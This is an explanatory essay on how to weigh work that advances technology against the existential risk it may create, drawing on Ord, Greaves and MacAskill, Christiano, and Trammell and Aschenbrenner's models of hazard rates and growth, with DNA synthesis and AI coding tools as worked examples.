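# Choosing What to Work On When Technological Progress Also Creates Catastrophic Risk

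## Why can useful work make the long-term future worse?

Technological progress has made most people's lives longer, healthier and richer, but it has also made it possible to do harm on a scale that earlier generations could not. A scientist, engineer or investor who wants to improve humanity's long-term prospects may therefore speed up the dangerous part of progress along with the good part. Philosophers, growth economists and writers on career choice have studied this problem, mostly since the early 2000s. They disagree about whether faster progress is good for the long run, which kinds of progress to favour, and how much one person's choice of project can change.

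An engineer who finds a cheaper way to make DNA could make it easier both to test treatments and to build a dangerous virus. DNA synthesis builds a strand chemically from a sequence stored on a computer, with no sample from a living thing. When microbiologists built the poliovirus genome this way in 2002, it cost $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has built a synthetic Ebola virus this way to find out faster whether treatments in use in the field work. But a small laboratory machine that can make segments of a DNA vaccine can also make sections of a disease-causing virus, according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024).

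Nobody is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. Many suppliers already check their orders voluntarily, and in June 2026 a group of scientists, technology executives and former officials asked US lawmakers to make the checks compulsory. In their open letter, which GEN published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories credit online DNA ordering with faster vaccine development and concede that the evidence on what AI means for present biological threats is "genuinely mixed". The engineer's improvement could also discourage voluntary checks. IFP warns that as DNA gets cheaper and profit margins shrink, suppliers who pay for checks lose more business to suppliers who skip them.

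A programmer whose tool helps other programmers work faster may also speed up AI research. Astral makes several such tools for Python, a programming language that AI researchers use heavily, and its founder says they are downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month (The Decoder, *OpenAI acquires Astral to bring Python's most popular dev tools*). In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral to speed up Codex, its AI system for writing software. OpenAI is a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. Three months earlier Anthropic, another frontier AI company, had announced that it was buying Bun, a general toolkit for the language JavaScript, for its own coding system, Claude Code. Any one such tool probably has a small effect on the pace of AI research, and the effect is hard to measure. But if faster AI research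 is dangerous, these tools, unlike cheap DNA, add to the danger even without a malicious customer.

### Catastrophe and the long-term trajectory

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes cases that leave people alive, such as a war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently. A world dictatorship that fell after eighty years would be terrible but not existential, though the people living under it could not be sure whether it was permanent. Greaves also points out that humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction should count. If our descendants changed so much that biologists would call them a new species,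 that need not be a loss.

To compare such an event with the ordinary benefits of a project, one needs a common measure. The philosopher Toby Ord offers one: Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity's situation at each moment as a curve against time. This curve is the long-term trajectory. If v(t) is its height at time t, and humanity's future lasts from now until time τ, then the total value of the future is the area underneath:

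V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

That area equals the average height multiplied by the length. Extinction cuts the curve off, and a permanent dictatorship flattens it. The measure works only if value is at least roughly a quantity whose parts one can assign to dates and add up. Ord says the measure leaves out any part of morality unrelated to value, such as a rule one must never break.

On this picture, a project's worth is the area between the curve humanity follows if the person does the work and the curve it would have followed otherwise. The difference between those two futures is the project's counterfactual effect. Suppose the engineer halves the price of DNA, and a rival would have done the same six months later. The counterfactual effect is then only about six months of cheaper DNA, for vaccine makers and everyone else.

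Whether a project does more good than harm can depend on how far ahead we count its effects. In an invented example, a project makes life 1 per cent better for everyone for fifty years, but adds a one-in-a-million chance of immediate extinction. Measured in years of the world as it is now, the benefit is 0.01 × 50, or half a year. If we count only those fifty years, the expected loss is 50 ÷ 1,000,000 years, ten thousand times smaller than the benefit, and the project seems worth doing. But if humanity could otherwise expect another million years at today's level, about what Ord thinks a typical species in our position could look forward to, the expected loss is one year. That is twice the benefit, so the project does more harm than good.

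With the same numbers, the person with the fifty-year horizon should refuse the project if the added risk is more than about one in a hundred, and the person with the million-year horizon should refuse it if the added risk is more than one in two million.

### How much weight the far future deserves

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today, including the choice of a career. Their main estimate of the number of future lives is 10²⁴, but they also use a far more cautious figure, 10¹⁴, which leaves out both space settlement and conscious machines. Even on the cautious figure, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth a million lives. Raising it by the same amount would be as bad as losing a million lives, so a useful product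 that increases the risk very slightly could do more harm than good.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares three ways of reducing catastrophic risk with nets that protect sleepers from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On the paper's cautious estimate of the number of future lives, $100 spent on preventing pandemics adds 0.02 lives and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids adds 0.00003, both fewer than the nets save. The same amount spent on AI risk adds the equivalent of 100 lives, but that result rests on Greaves and MacAskill's own rough judgements of how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much money would help, and they say plainly that no hard quantitative evidence exists. On the main estimate of future lives, all three do far more good than the nets.

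Greaves and MacAskill argue that actions today can affect the far future because a few conditions, most obviously extinction, last once the world enters them. Even a small change in the chance of entering one therefore has a lasting effect. They accept that the effects of some decisions fade, or become impossible to predict, long before the far future.

Many people reject this weighting, for different reasons. Economists commonly give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. Ord accepts this for money, because people in the future will probably be richer and benefit less from each extra dollar, but he doesn't discount wellbeing merely because it comes later. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people in the distant future have rights against us now, but weaker ones than people already alive, because they are still only "expected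 persons". He considers this incompatible with Greaves and MacAskill's position. His view still makes the long-term future a key moral priority, and he allows that some rights of future people can override some of ours.

Others care about making lives good but see no comparable value in creating more good lives. On this view, the lives that extinction would prevent are no great loss, though according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, we could still affect how well future people live, for instance by guiding the development of superintelligent AI. Greaves mentions two other reasons for doubt. Some people give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness, and some think humans do so much harm to other species that early human extinction would be a net gain. Greaves and MacAskill also concede that their argument may need the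 assumption that a tiny chance of an enormous loss counts in full, which many thoughtful people would not accept.

Almost all of these critics have reason to worry about catastrophe. An engineered pandemic would kill people alive now, and someone who considers only the next fifty years would still reject a project that added several percentage points of risk. The dispute matters most when the added risk is very small, as it is for most individual projects.

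### How a project changes the risk

A project can change the risk of existential catastrophe by changing when everything happens, which technologies come first, or who has money, skill and influence.

Changes in when things happen are the easiest to overlook, because they come from work that helps nearly everyone do what they were already doing. The programmer's tool is like this at first. In the pure case, called advancing progress, every kind of progress arrives earlier by the same amount and in the same order. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky compares this to rowing a ship faster towards wherever it is already heading. He thinks rowing has improved most people's lives over the past two centuries, but he admits that he does not really know why, and he would approach a dramatic acceleration with caution. Whether a uniform speed-up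 helps the long run is disputed, partly because it may also bring forward humanity's end, as *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, published by Forethought, explains.

The order in which technologies arrive matters because a defence is most useful if it exists before the attack. IFP expects a period when many people can engineer dangerous organisms but the world has not yet deployed vaccines and protective equipment against them. Deployment takes time. Although the COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Getting cheap DNA a year sooner could lengthen the dangerous period, whereas speeding up vaccine production a year sooner could shorten it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, a policy known as differential technology development.

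Karnofsky calls this sort of effort "steering". He knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years ahead and successfully changed it. He still favours steering because he thinks advanced AI and climate change are easier to foresee than the great changes of the past were.

A project also leaves particular people more or less able to achieve their aims. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and Shovelain, 2020) suggests asking how good a person's or institution's aims are, how well it understands the world, and how much it can get done. More money or influence is a benefit if the recipient has good aims and sound plans, but someone with good aims and a mistaken plan will only carry out the mistake faster. The paper therefore considers it safer to improve understanding than to add power,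 and safer still to improve aims. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise lists "empowering responsible actors" among its recommendations, but it is hard to decide who is responsible. When Astral's staff agreed to join OpenAI, skill moved to one frontier AI company, and people who disagree about OpenAI will disagree about whether that made the world safer.

One project can work in all three ways, and the effects may offset each other. The engineer's cheap DNA speeds up biology generally and may let attackers get ahead of defenders. It also gives small research teams abilities that only major institutions used to have, and some of those teams will work on vaccines.

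### Kinds of work, and the dilemma

It helps to judge three kinds of work separately. Ordinary product work means building and selling goods or software, such as bicycles or accounting software, with no aim of affecting catastrophic risk. A second kind directly advances a technology that could contribute to a catastrophe. The engineer's work does this, even though the motive is medical, and so does capabilities work, whose main effect is to make the most advanced AI systems more powerful. A third kind is meant to reduce risk, such as checking DNA orders or researching how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, but it may not have that effect.

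People can move from one kind of work to another without changing what they do all day. Astral's programmers were doing ordinary product work when they wrote their tools, and the sale brought those tools much closer to capabilities work. The division also doesn't rank projects from good to bad. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of malaria nets, which may be well worth distributing because they save children, even if they do nothing about catastrophic risk.

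A simple rule of refusing all work that adds to technology or wealth would give up real benefits, many of them to people who are ill or poor now. Wiblin (2016), in *If tech progress might be bad, what should we tell people about it?*, acknowledges how offensive it sounds to suggest that poor people would be better left poor. The rule might also give up protection. Wiblin notes that people could now deflect an asteroid, which no earlier society could have done. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on customers ordering DNA cost $1.18 each, against $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. That saving makes a safeguard affordable, and it came from general progress in AI, which someone following the rule would have refused to work on.

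The opposite rule is to accept any work that customers or patients find useful. The engineer and the programmer both pass easily, but so would someone whose useful product brought a catastrophe closer, because usefulness to the buyer does not measure the effect on everyone else.

Wiblin suggests replacing both rules with a question: if we knew that technological progress was, on average, neutral for the long run, would this particular project still be better than average? An engineer who lowers the price of DNA and builds order checks into the same product has at least some reason to answer yes. The programmer, whose tool helps everyone who writes software, has much less reason to.

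## Is it good for the long-term future if everything simply happens sooner?

Wiblin's question assumes that technological progress is, on average, neutral for the long run, which may seem odd given how much good it does in the short run. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), the economist Matt Clancy estimated the value of a small boost to progress that raises growth in US income per person from the usual 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent for one year. Each American would be about $90 a year richer from then on, which adds up to $765 billion over the 25 years before the average American retires. Medicine would also improve slightly faster that year, adding 1.8 days to life expectancy. Those days are worth another $479 billion at the low end of the US government's estimates of the value of a year of life. Moving progress forward by roughly eighteen days would therefore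 be worth about $1.2 trillion to the United States alone.

That rough sum covers only people alive now. Clancy got the same total from a more detailed model that includes future generations but discounts later benefits. Someone who cares equally about every generation also needs to know how those eighteen days affect people thousands of years from now.

### Why the benefits of speed might not last

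In *How useful is "Progress"?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that making everything happen sooner may do very little for the long-term future, because it changes when humanity reaches that future without changing what that future is like.

Christiano explained his reasoning at length in 2014. People usually argue for progress by extrapolating from history. Science, technology and wealth have accompanied better lives for centuries, so more of them should keep making lives better. Christiano replies that we know why they have gone together. Better technology improves life for the people who have it and makes the next improvements easier. Once we understand this mechanism, the historical record gives us no reason to expect benefits that the mechanism would not produce, and we can ask how long it will keep working.

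Growth can't continue forever. Christiano uses an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson. If growth continued at even a hundredth of its present rate for a hundredth of the time the sun has left, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth vastly more than the whole of modern society. So if humanity survives that long, growth must slow almost to nothing long before humanity's time is up. Our distant descendants will live in a "saturated" world, where progress has run its course, and their lives will be much the same whether humanity got there a century earlier or later. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant to live through, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years early.

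Faster progress could still matter if it left humanity better able to survive some crisis. Christiano argues that people cause nearly all the crises that could permanently change humanity's prospects. Faster development brings both vaccines and engineered viruses sooner, at almost the same rate. He allows that faster progress might make people kinder or institutions better, but considers this much more speculative than the observation that progress has cured diseases.

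On this view, the overall pace of progress matters less than how fast people gain the ability to create problems compared with the ability to solve them. Christiano judges differential progress, which changes that balance, to be about ten times as important as the overall pace. He offers no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a rough judgment. For example, he thought faster AI progress would hugely benefit the present generation, but that understanding where AI was heading was probably more important.

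Progress is still important for people now living. If only the next hundred years counted, or perhaps even the next five hundred, Christiano thinks the ordinary case for progress would be right and progress would matter more than almost anything else. He believes society underrates these near-term benefits, and he finds his own position painful because slower growth would leave living people and their grandchildren much worse off.

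### Threats that arrive on a date

One reader of the 2014 essay objected that the timing of some dangers does not depend on how advanced we are. Humanity's chances against an asteroid, a supervolcano or a hostile alien civilisation would depend on how advanced humanity was when it arrived or erupted. The same reader argued that we know how to make progress faster but have no clear examples of people deliberately changing its direction for the better.

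Christiano put the combined risk from natural disasters and aliens at under 0.01 per cent a year. If humanity will one day be safe from asteroids, getting there a year sooner removes one year of exposure, and so lowers the total risk by at most 0.01 percentage points. One reader objected that the annual risk adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a thousand years, but Christiano pointed out that the benefit of getting there a year sooner is the same however long the wait.

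A whole year is also far more than anyone could realistically gain. If all the world's progress went 1 per cent faster for a year, humanity would end up a hundredth of a year ahead, and the risk would fall by at most one in a million. Cutting the natural risk directly by 1 per cent for one year would do just as much good and would surely cost less, because so few people work on it now. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction lower still, at under one in a thousand per century, because our species has survived about 2,000 centuries.

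The reader's point about direction is harder to dismiss. Christiano named research on institutions and human decision-making as work that has succeeded before, but he gave little detail, and Karnofsky had difficulty finding successful precedents for "steering". Still, being able to change the speed of progress reliably is not much use without knowing whether faster is better.

Another reader raised a possibility that Christiano's argument omits. If the saturated world is far better than ours, giving up one year of the present for one more year of that world would be a large gain. Whether humanity gets the extra year depends on what eventually ends its history.

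### Four ways to change the curve

Ord gives the most careful analysis of this question. He represents the total value of the future as the area under a curve and defines four simple changes to that curve.

An *advancement* purely advances progress, shifting the whole curve left by a fixed number of years. A *speed-up* squeezes the curve, so that humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount at every later moment, as permanently saving a species might do. An *enhancement* raises it by the same percentage at every later moment, which could happen if people improved humanity's values shortly before those values became permanent.

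When the changes are small, the value of each depends on only a few quantities. Below, "now", "end" and "average" stand for the curve's current height, final height and average height over the future, and T is the length of the future in years.

| Change | Value if the end date is fixed | Value if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years | (end − now) × d | −now × d |
| Speed-up by a factor g | (end − average) × (1 − 1/g) × T | −average × (1 − 1/g) × T |
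| Gain of h per year | h × T | timing unaffected |
| Enhancement by a factor g | (g − 1) × average × T | timing unaffected |

Many projects that look like one of the other three kinds of change are really advancements. Someone else would usually have made a scientific discovery eventually, so making it sooner is an advancement, even if it seems to improve every later year. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks the first farmers probably just made it happen sooner. Scholars disagree more about whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened if it had not started as it did.

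The formula for the value of an advancement does not include the length of the future. A year's advance keeps humanity a year ahead forever, but it is worth no more in a billion-year future than in a million-year one, unless the longer future also reaches greater heights.

### When the end date moves

A simple example shows why the end date matters so much. In it, humanity has ten years left, and quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 to 10. We then consider what happens if all progress comes a year earlier. If humanity survives after quality of life reaches 10, quality of life stays at 10.

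| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 55 |
| A year early, fixed end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 64 |
| A year early, end date also a year earlier | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 54 |

With a fixed end date, humanity gives up a year at level 1 and gets another year at level 10, a gain of 9. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity gives up the year at level 1 without getting another at level 10, a loss of 1. Life is better in each of the first nine years in both cases. In the second case, the whole loss falls in the tenth year, when humanity no longer exists.

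Ord made this argument in his 2024 essay for Forethought. Progress would not change the date of some possible endings, such as the sun burning out or an asteroid strike. It would bring others forward, such as nuclear war, running out of resources, or a slow decline under accumulated bureaucracy. Ord doesn't say which kind is likelier, and he insists he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad. He objects that people who praise progress rarely mention the question. Historians can show that progress has improved life up to now, but historians writing in year nine of the example could show that too, whichever way things were about to end. Economists often miss the problem because their models let progress continue for ever. Each year can then take its improvement from the next without end, which reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme.

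In this example, faster progress has a positive expected value if the probability p of a fixed end date is more than one in ten, since the expected result is 9p − (1 − p). More generally, p has to be greater than the present quality of life divided by the final quality of life. Ord calls this a promising way to save the case for progress.

Bringing everything forward by a year is also good on the view that the world currently contains more bad than good, perhaps because of the suffering of animals on factory farms. Doing so skips a year of such a world, which is an improvement even if the end comes a year sooner. When a reader raised this with Ord, he agreed that it could well be correct, though it is not the usual argument for progress.

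Some readers also doubted that a small change today could still matter at the end of history, since the effects of most actions fade within a few centuries, but the argument doesn't need events to follow a timetable. Another reader supposed that luck plays a large part and that the chance of extinction in any year depends only on how advanced society is. In that case, jumping ahead still loses whatever value humanity would have created on the way to the more advanced stage, just as in the example, provided humanity would almost certainly have reached that stage anyway. If it might have died out on the way, the jump also avoids some danger, and we need hazard-rate models to tell which effect is larger.

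### Betting on the better future

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, takes up the question of probabilities. It starts from the premise that a civilisation that lasts until some natural end has probably spread across space, governed itself wisely and had a long time to improve. Futures with a fixed end date should therefore contain much more value than futures that end through humanity's own inventions. If we can't tell which kind of future we are in, we should act as though we are in the kind with more at stake, where faster progress helps.

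The essay also explains how this could fail. If self-inflicted endings are fifteen times as likely, and the other futures are only ten times as valuable, slowing down is the better bet. In the ten-year example, fifteen chances of losing 1 outweigh one chance of gaining 9. But if the final year were a hundred times as good as the present, one chance of gaining 99 would easily outweigh those losses. Ord thinks the average future century could be a billion times as valuable as ours. If humanity's last years were that good, a very small chance of a fixed end date would be enough to make speeding up the better bet.

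This seems to replace one difficulty with another, since the answer now depends on a huge payoff multiplied by a probability that nobody can estimate. It also depends on how good humanity's last years are, because the additional year comes at the end and not at the peak, and it might be a poor one if the last stars are fading by then.

Even if speeding up progress is a bet worth taking, the alternatives may be better. Ord compares advancing progress by one year with improving humanity's chance of surviving near-term dangers. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, mostly at a high level, the advancement is worth about as much as raising that chance by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since advancing the world by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. In his 2025 contribution to *Summary thread essays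 on longtermism chapters*, he adds that pure advancements could compete if value kept growing exponentially until humanity's end, which he considers unlikely.

### Discounting the last year

A person can avoid Ord's conclusion by giving less weight to wellbeing merely because it comes later. In the ten-year example, a discount rate of a little over 2 per cent a year turns the overall loss into a small gain, because nine small improvements come before the one large loss. But at 2 per cent a year, about 400 million deaths a thousand years from now count for as much as one death today.

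In the Forethought essay, Ord says such a defence of progress amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". He also cites experiments in which people choosing for others, such as their children or future generations, hardly cared when a benefit arrived. In the thread *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, on a forum for advocates of progress, someone asked for the best argument for discounting value itself. Nobody offered one, but the thread was too short for that to show much.

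A more defensible reason to discount the future is that future people may never exist. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) compares the risk of individual death with the risk of human extinction. Having children can partly offset the impatience that comes from knowing one will die, but the risk of extinction makes people more impatient in every case the paper considers. However, applying a fixed discount for this risk assumes that progress doesn't affect when humanity goes extinct, which is the point in dispute.

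A more impatient society does not always have more reason to favour speed, either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, includes a scenario in which AI speeds up economic growth and the growth itself raises the risk of extinction. A more impatient society cares less about both the possibility of dying out later and the wealth that would come later.

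### If progress might stop

Ord compares the expected course of progress with the same course happening a year earlier, but many advocates of progress don't think we can count on the expected course. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, a conversation with the writer Jason Crawford, says these advocates see progress as fragile and dependent on people who keep pushing, while effective altruists (EAs) tend to see it as almost unstoppable. Most inventive periods in history soon died out, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going.

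Ord accepts that preventing a permanent halt could be a good reason to protect progress. In the ten-year example, a world stuck at 1 would total 10 instead of 55, so preventing the halt would be worth 45, far more than anything gained or lost by moving a year ahead. But if the stuck world lasted a hundred years because it never invented the thing that would have destroyed it, its total would be 100, which is more than the 55 it would have reached with progress.

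Some people add that a society that stops growing will decline and become easier to destroy. Ord finds it plausible that steady growth of 3 to 5 per cent a year keeps the world stable. But that would be a reason to raise growth from 2 per cent, and perhaps not from 5. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* goes further and treats permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could. Even if that is correct, achieving it a year later is very different from never achieving it.

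### People alive today

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favors faster AI progress mainly for the sake of the billions of people alive now, who would get medical advances sooner and become much richer. He does not base his case on the distant future, arguing that effects over billions of years are so hard to predict that they deserve less weight. For example, hardly anyone would agree to a disastrous war because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

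This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know how human history will end. It applies equally to the hope of an extra year in a far better world, so Barnett is left with the near-term benefits, which Christiano never disputed. But the end may not be far off, and if a new technology killed everyone within a few decades, the dead would include the people Barnett most wants to help.

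## Does faster progress make catastrophe more or less likely?

People have created most of the risk of existential catastrophe with new technology, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress would usually reduce that risk. They think the world is already dangerous, and that slowing everything down would keep humanity in danger for longer.

### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

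Their argument starts from the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance that humanity survives until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫ δ(t) dt), from t = 0 to t = T

The integral adds up each year's hazard rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the total over the whole future "cumulative risk". A century at 0.2 per cent a year adds 100 × 0.002, or 0.2, so humanity's chance of surviving that century is exp(−0.2), about 82 per cent.

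Now suppose that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Some inventions raise it, such as methods for engineering viruses, and others lower it, such as ways to detect new diseases early. Let A be the level of technology, and let r(A) be the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level. Moving up by a small amount dA then takes dA ÷ r(A) years, so we can add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

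cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ r(A) dA, from today's level of technology upwards

State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Faster progress reduces it, because humanity passes through the same levels but spends less time at each. If progress goes twice as fast, the dangerous century takes 50 years and adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.2, which raises the chance of survival to about 90 per cent.

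Faster progress can lower the total risk even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year for the first half of a dangerous century and 0.3 per cent a year for the second half. At the usual speed, the chance of a catastrophe is about 5 per cent in the next 50 years and 18 per cent over the whole century. At twice the speed, the dangerous period ends after 50 years, and the total chance of a catastrophe is nearly 10 per cent. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that people who care mainly about the short term could therefore have a reason to slow technology down. This is odd because the usual worry about speed comes from people who care about the long term.

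All of this assumes that the danger will pass. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, cumulative risk grows without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary burst of progress then changes only when it happens, which matters for Ord's argument about humanity's last year but not for the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that anyone who hopes for a long future must hope that we live in a temporary "time of perils". On their assumptions, faster progress during such a period lowers the chance of catastrophe.

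Stopping progress would eventually be fatal in this model, because the hazard rate would stay at its current level forever. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five thousand. Going back to a safer time would not help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard rate might be much lower at first, but humanity would probably have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again.

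### When going faster does not help

Some risk, called transition risk, comes from the step to a new technology, however long the world waits before or after it. A laboratory might make a new virus, or a company might switch on an AI system whose effects are immediate and unknown. If humanity takes a hundred such steps, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, it has an 82 per cent chance of surviving them all, whether they take 100 years or 50. The economist Charles Jones assumed that risk works this way in a 2016 model. He compared it to Russian roulette, where a player can avoid the remaining shots by stopping but can't improve the odds of surviving them by taking them more slowly.

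Faster progress can also make catastrophe more likely. Suppose that some form of protection will arrive in year 100 however fast technology advances, perhaps because it depends on a treaty that takes decades to negotiate. If a dangerous technology arrives in year 50, humanity is exposed to it for 50 years. If faster progress brings the technology forward to year 25, the exposure lasts 75 years.

| Source of the risk | Slower progress | Faster progress |
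|---|---|---|
| Living through a dangerous period at 0.2% a year | 100 years, 82% survival | 50 years, 90% survival |
| Taking 100 new steps at 0.2% each | 100 years, 82% survival | 50 years, 82% survival |
| Waiting at 0.2% a year for protection that arrives in year 100 | Danger starts in year 50, 90% survival | Danger starts in year 25, 86% survival |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example of the same problem. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks as 1 ÷ (1 + t)² however fast technology grows. Technology grows as (1 + t) to some power k. If k is one half, the hazard rate falls as (1 + t)^(−1.5), cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If k is one and a half, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but only as (1 + t)^(−0.5), which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite,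 so the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

This example does not contradict their main result, which applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In practice, some things usually speed up more than others. For example, a tool that halves the time programmers need to write software doesn't help diplomats reach an agreement any faster.

Transition risk can also depend on speed. In the paper, transition risk per year is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Dividing by speed, as before, gives a cumulative risk proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed cancels out. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative risk. ζ might be that high because people can't watch many experiments at once as carefully as they watch one.

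### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

The argument so far gives no reason to think the danger will ever pass. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, speeding it up and hoping the trend reverses is a poor plan. They try to show why the danger might pass by adding to their model a government that can give up some consumption for safety. The government could, for example, ban a risky production method or pay for a system that detects pandemics early.

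People in a poor society gain a lot from extra consumption and have less to lose if civilisation ends, so it makes sense for them to adopt risky technologies as they arrive. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and their lives become more valuable to them, so they give up a growing share of what they could consume in exchange for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution that gets worse as countries industrialise and improves once they are rich.

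How much consumption people will give up for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has an upper limit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the coefficient is above 1, as many estimates for individuals are. At exactly 1, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly for humanity to have that chance.

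The model also assumes that a society could lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all its gains from new technology on safety. If that were impossible, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the end of civilisation.

They simulate the curve with a coefficient of 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a current hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk at slightly over 0.1 per cent a year. The gain is small for moving the whole world forward a decade, but their argument rests on its direction, since a person who expected speed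 to raise the risk would have predicted a loss.

In the model, expecting faster growth also leads a society to spend more on safety now, because it has a better future to protect.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. People who think reducing existential risk has enormous value usually assume the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time. Thorstad argues that there is little evidence for this, according to a summary of his work from the Global Priorities Institute. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have defended the idea surprisingly little, and offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they reply that the new model is robust to his criticism, though they don't go through it point by point.

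This answers part of the objection. A rich society could have good reasons to make itself much safer, so belief in a time of perils need not be wishful thinking. But governments may not act on those reasons. Jones found that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and other researchers have found that the cost of complying with major safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. People buy much of this safety for themselves or their own country, whereas most of the benefit of reducing existential risk goes to foreigners and to people who do not exist yet. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh gave similar reasons for expecting markets and governments to spend too little on reducing this risk, in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026).

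Competition between countries could weaken the link further. When Aschenbrenner posted his first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman objected that rivalry drives countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they become. A country that feared its neighbour's weapons might spend its new wealth on weapons of its own.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against reading their result as an argument for leaving technology unregulated, since in their model growth makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They accept that bad enough policy could weaken or reverse the result, but say that a slowdown would reduce risk only if the failure of policy were severe and lasting. The world may well meet that condition. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk.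 Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of the relevant spending, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts that also have other purposes.

### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner shifted their emphasis somewhat in a December 2025 revision. In the 2024 abstract, they stressed that acceleration usually lowers risk. In the new one, they focus on the rate of technological growth that minimizes cumulative risk, which they say is "typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). Faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between the two.

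2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article, quotes the revised paper's explanation that if experiments become more dangerous when more of them happen at once, faster growth adds transition risk while it reduces state risk. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

In an invented example, developing a set of technologies at today's speed carries a state risk of 0.1 and a transition risk of 0.025. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so the total falls from 0.125 to 0.1. Doubling the speed again brings the total back to 0.125. The total risk in this example is lowest at twice today's speed.

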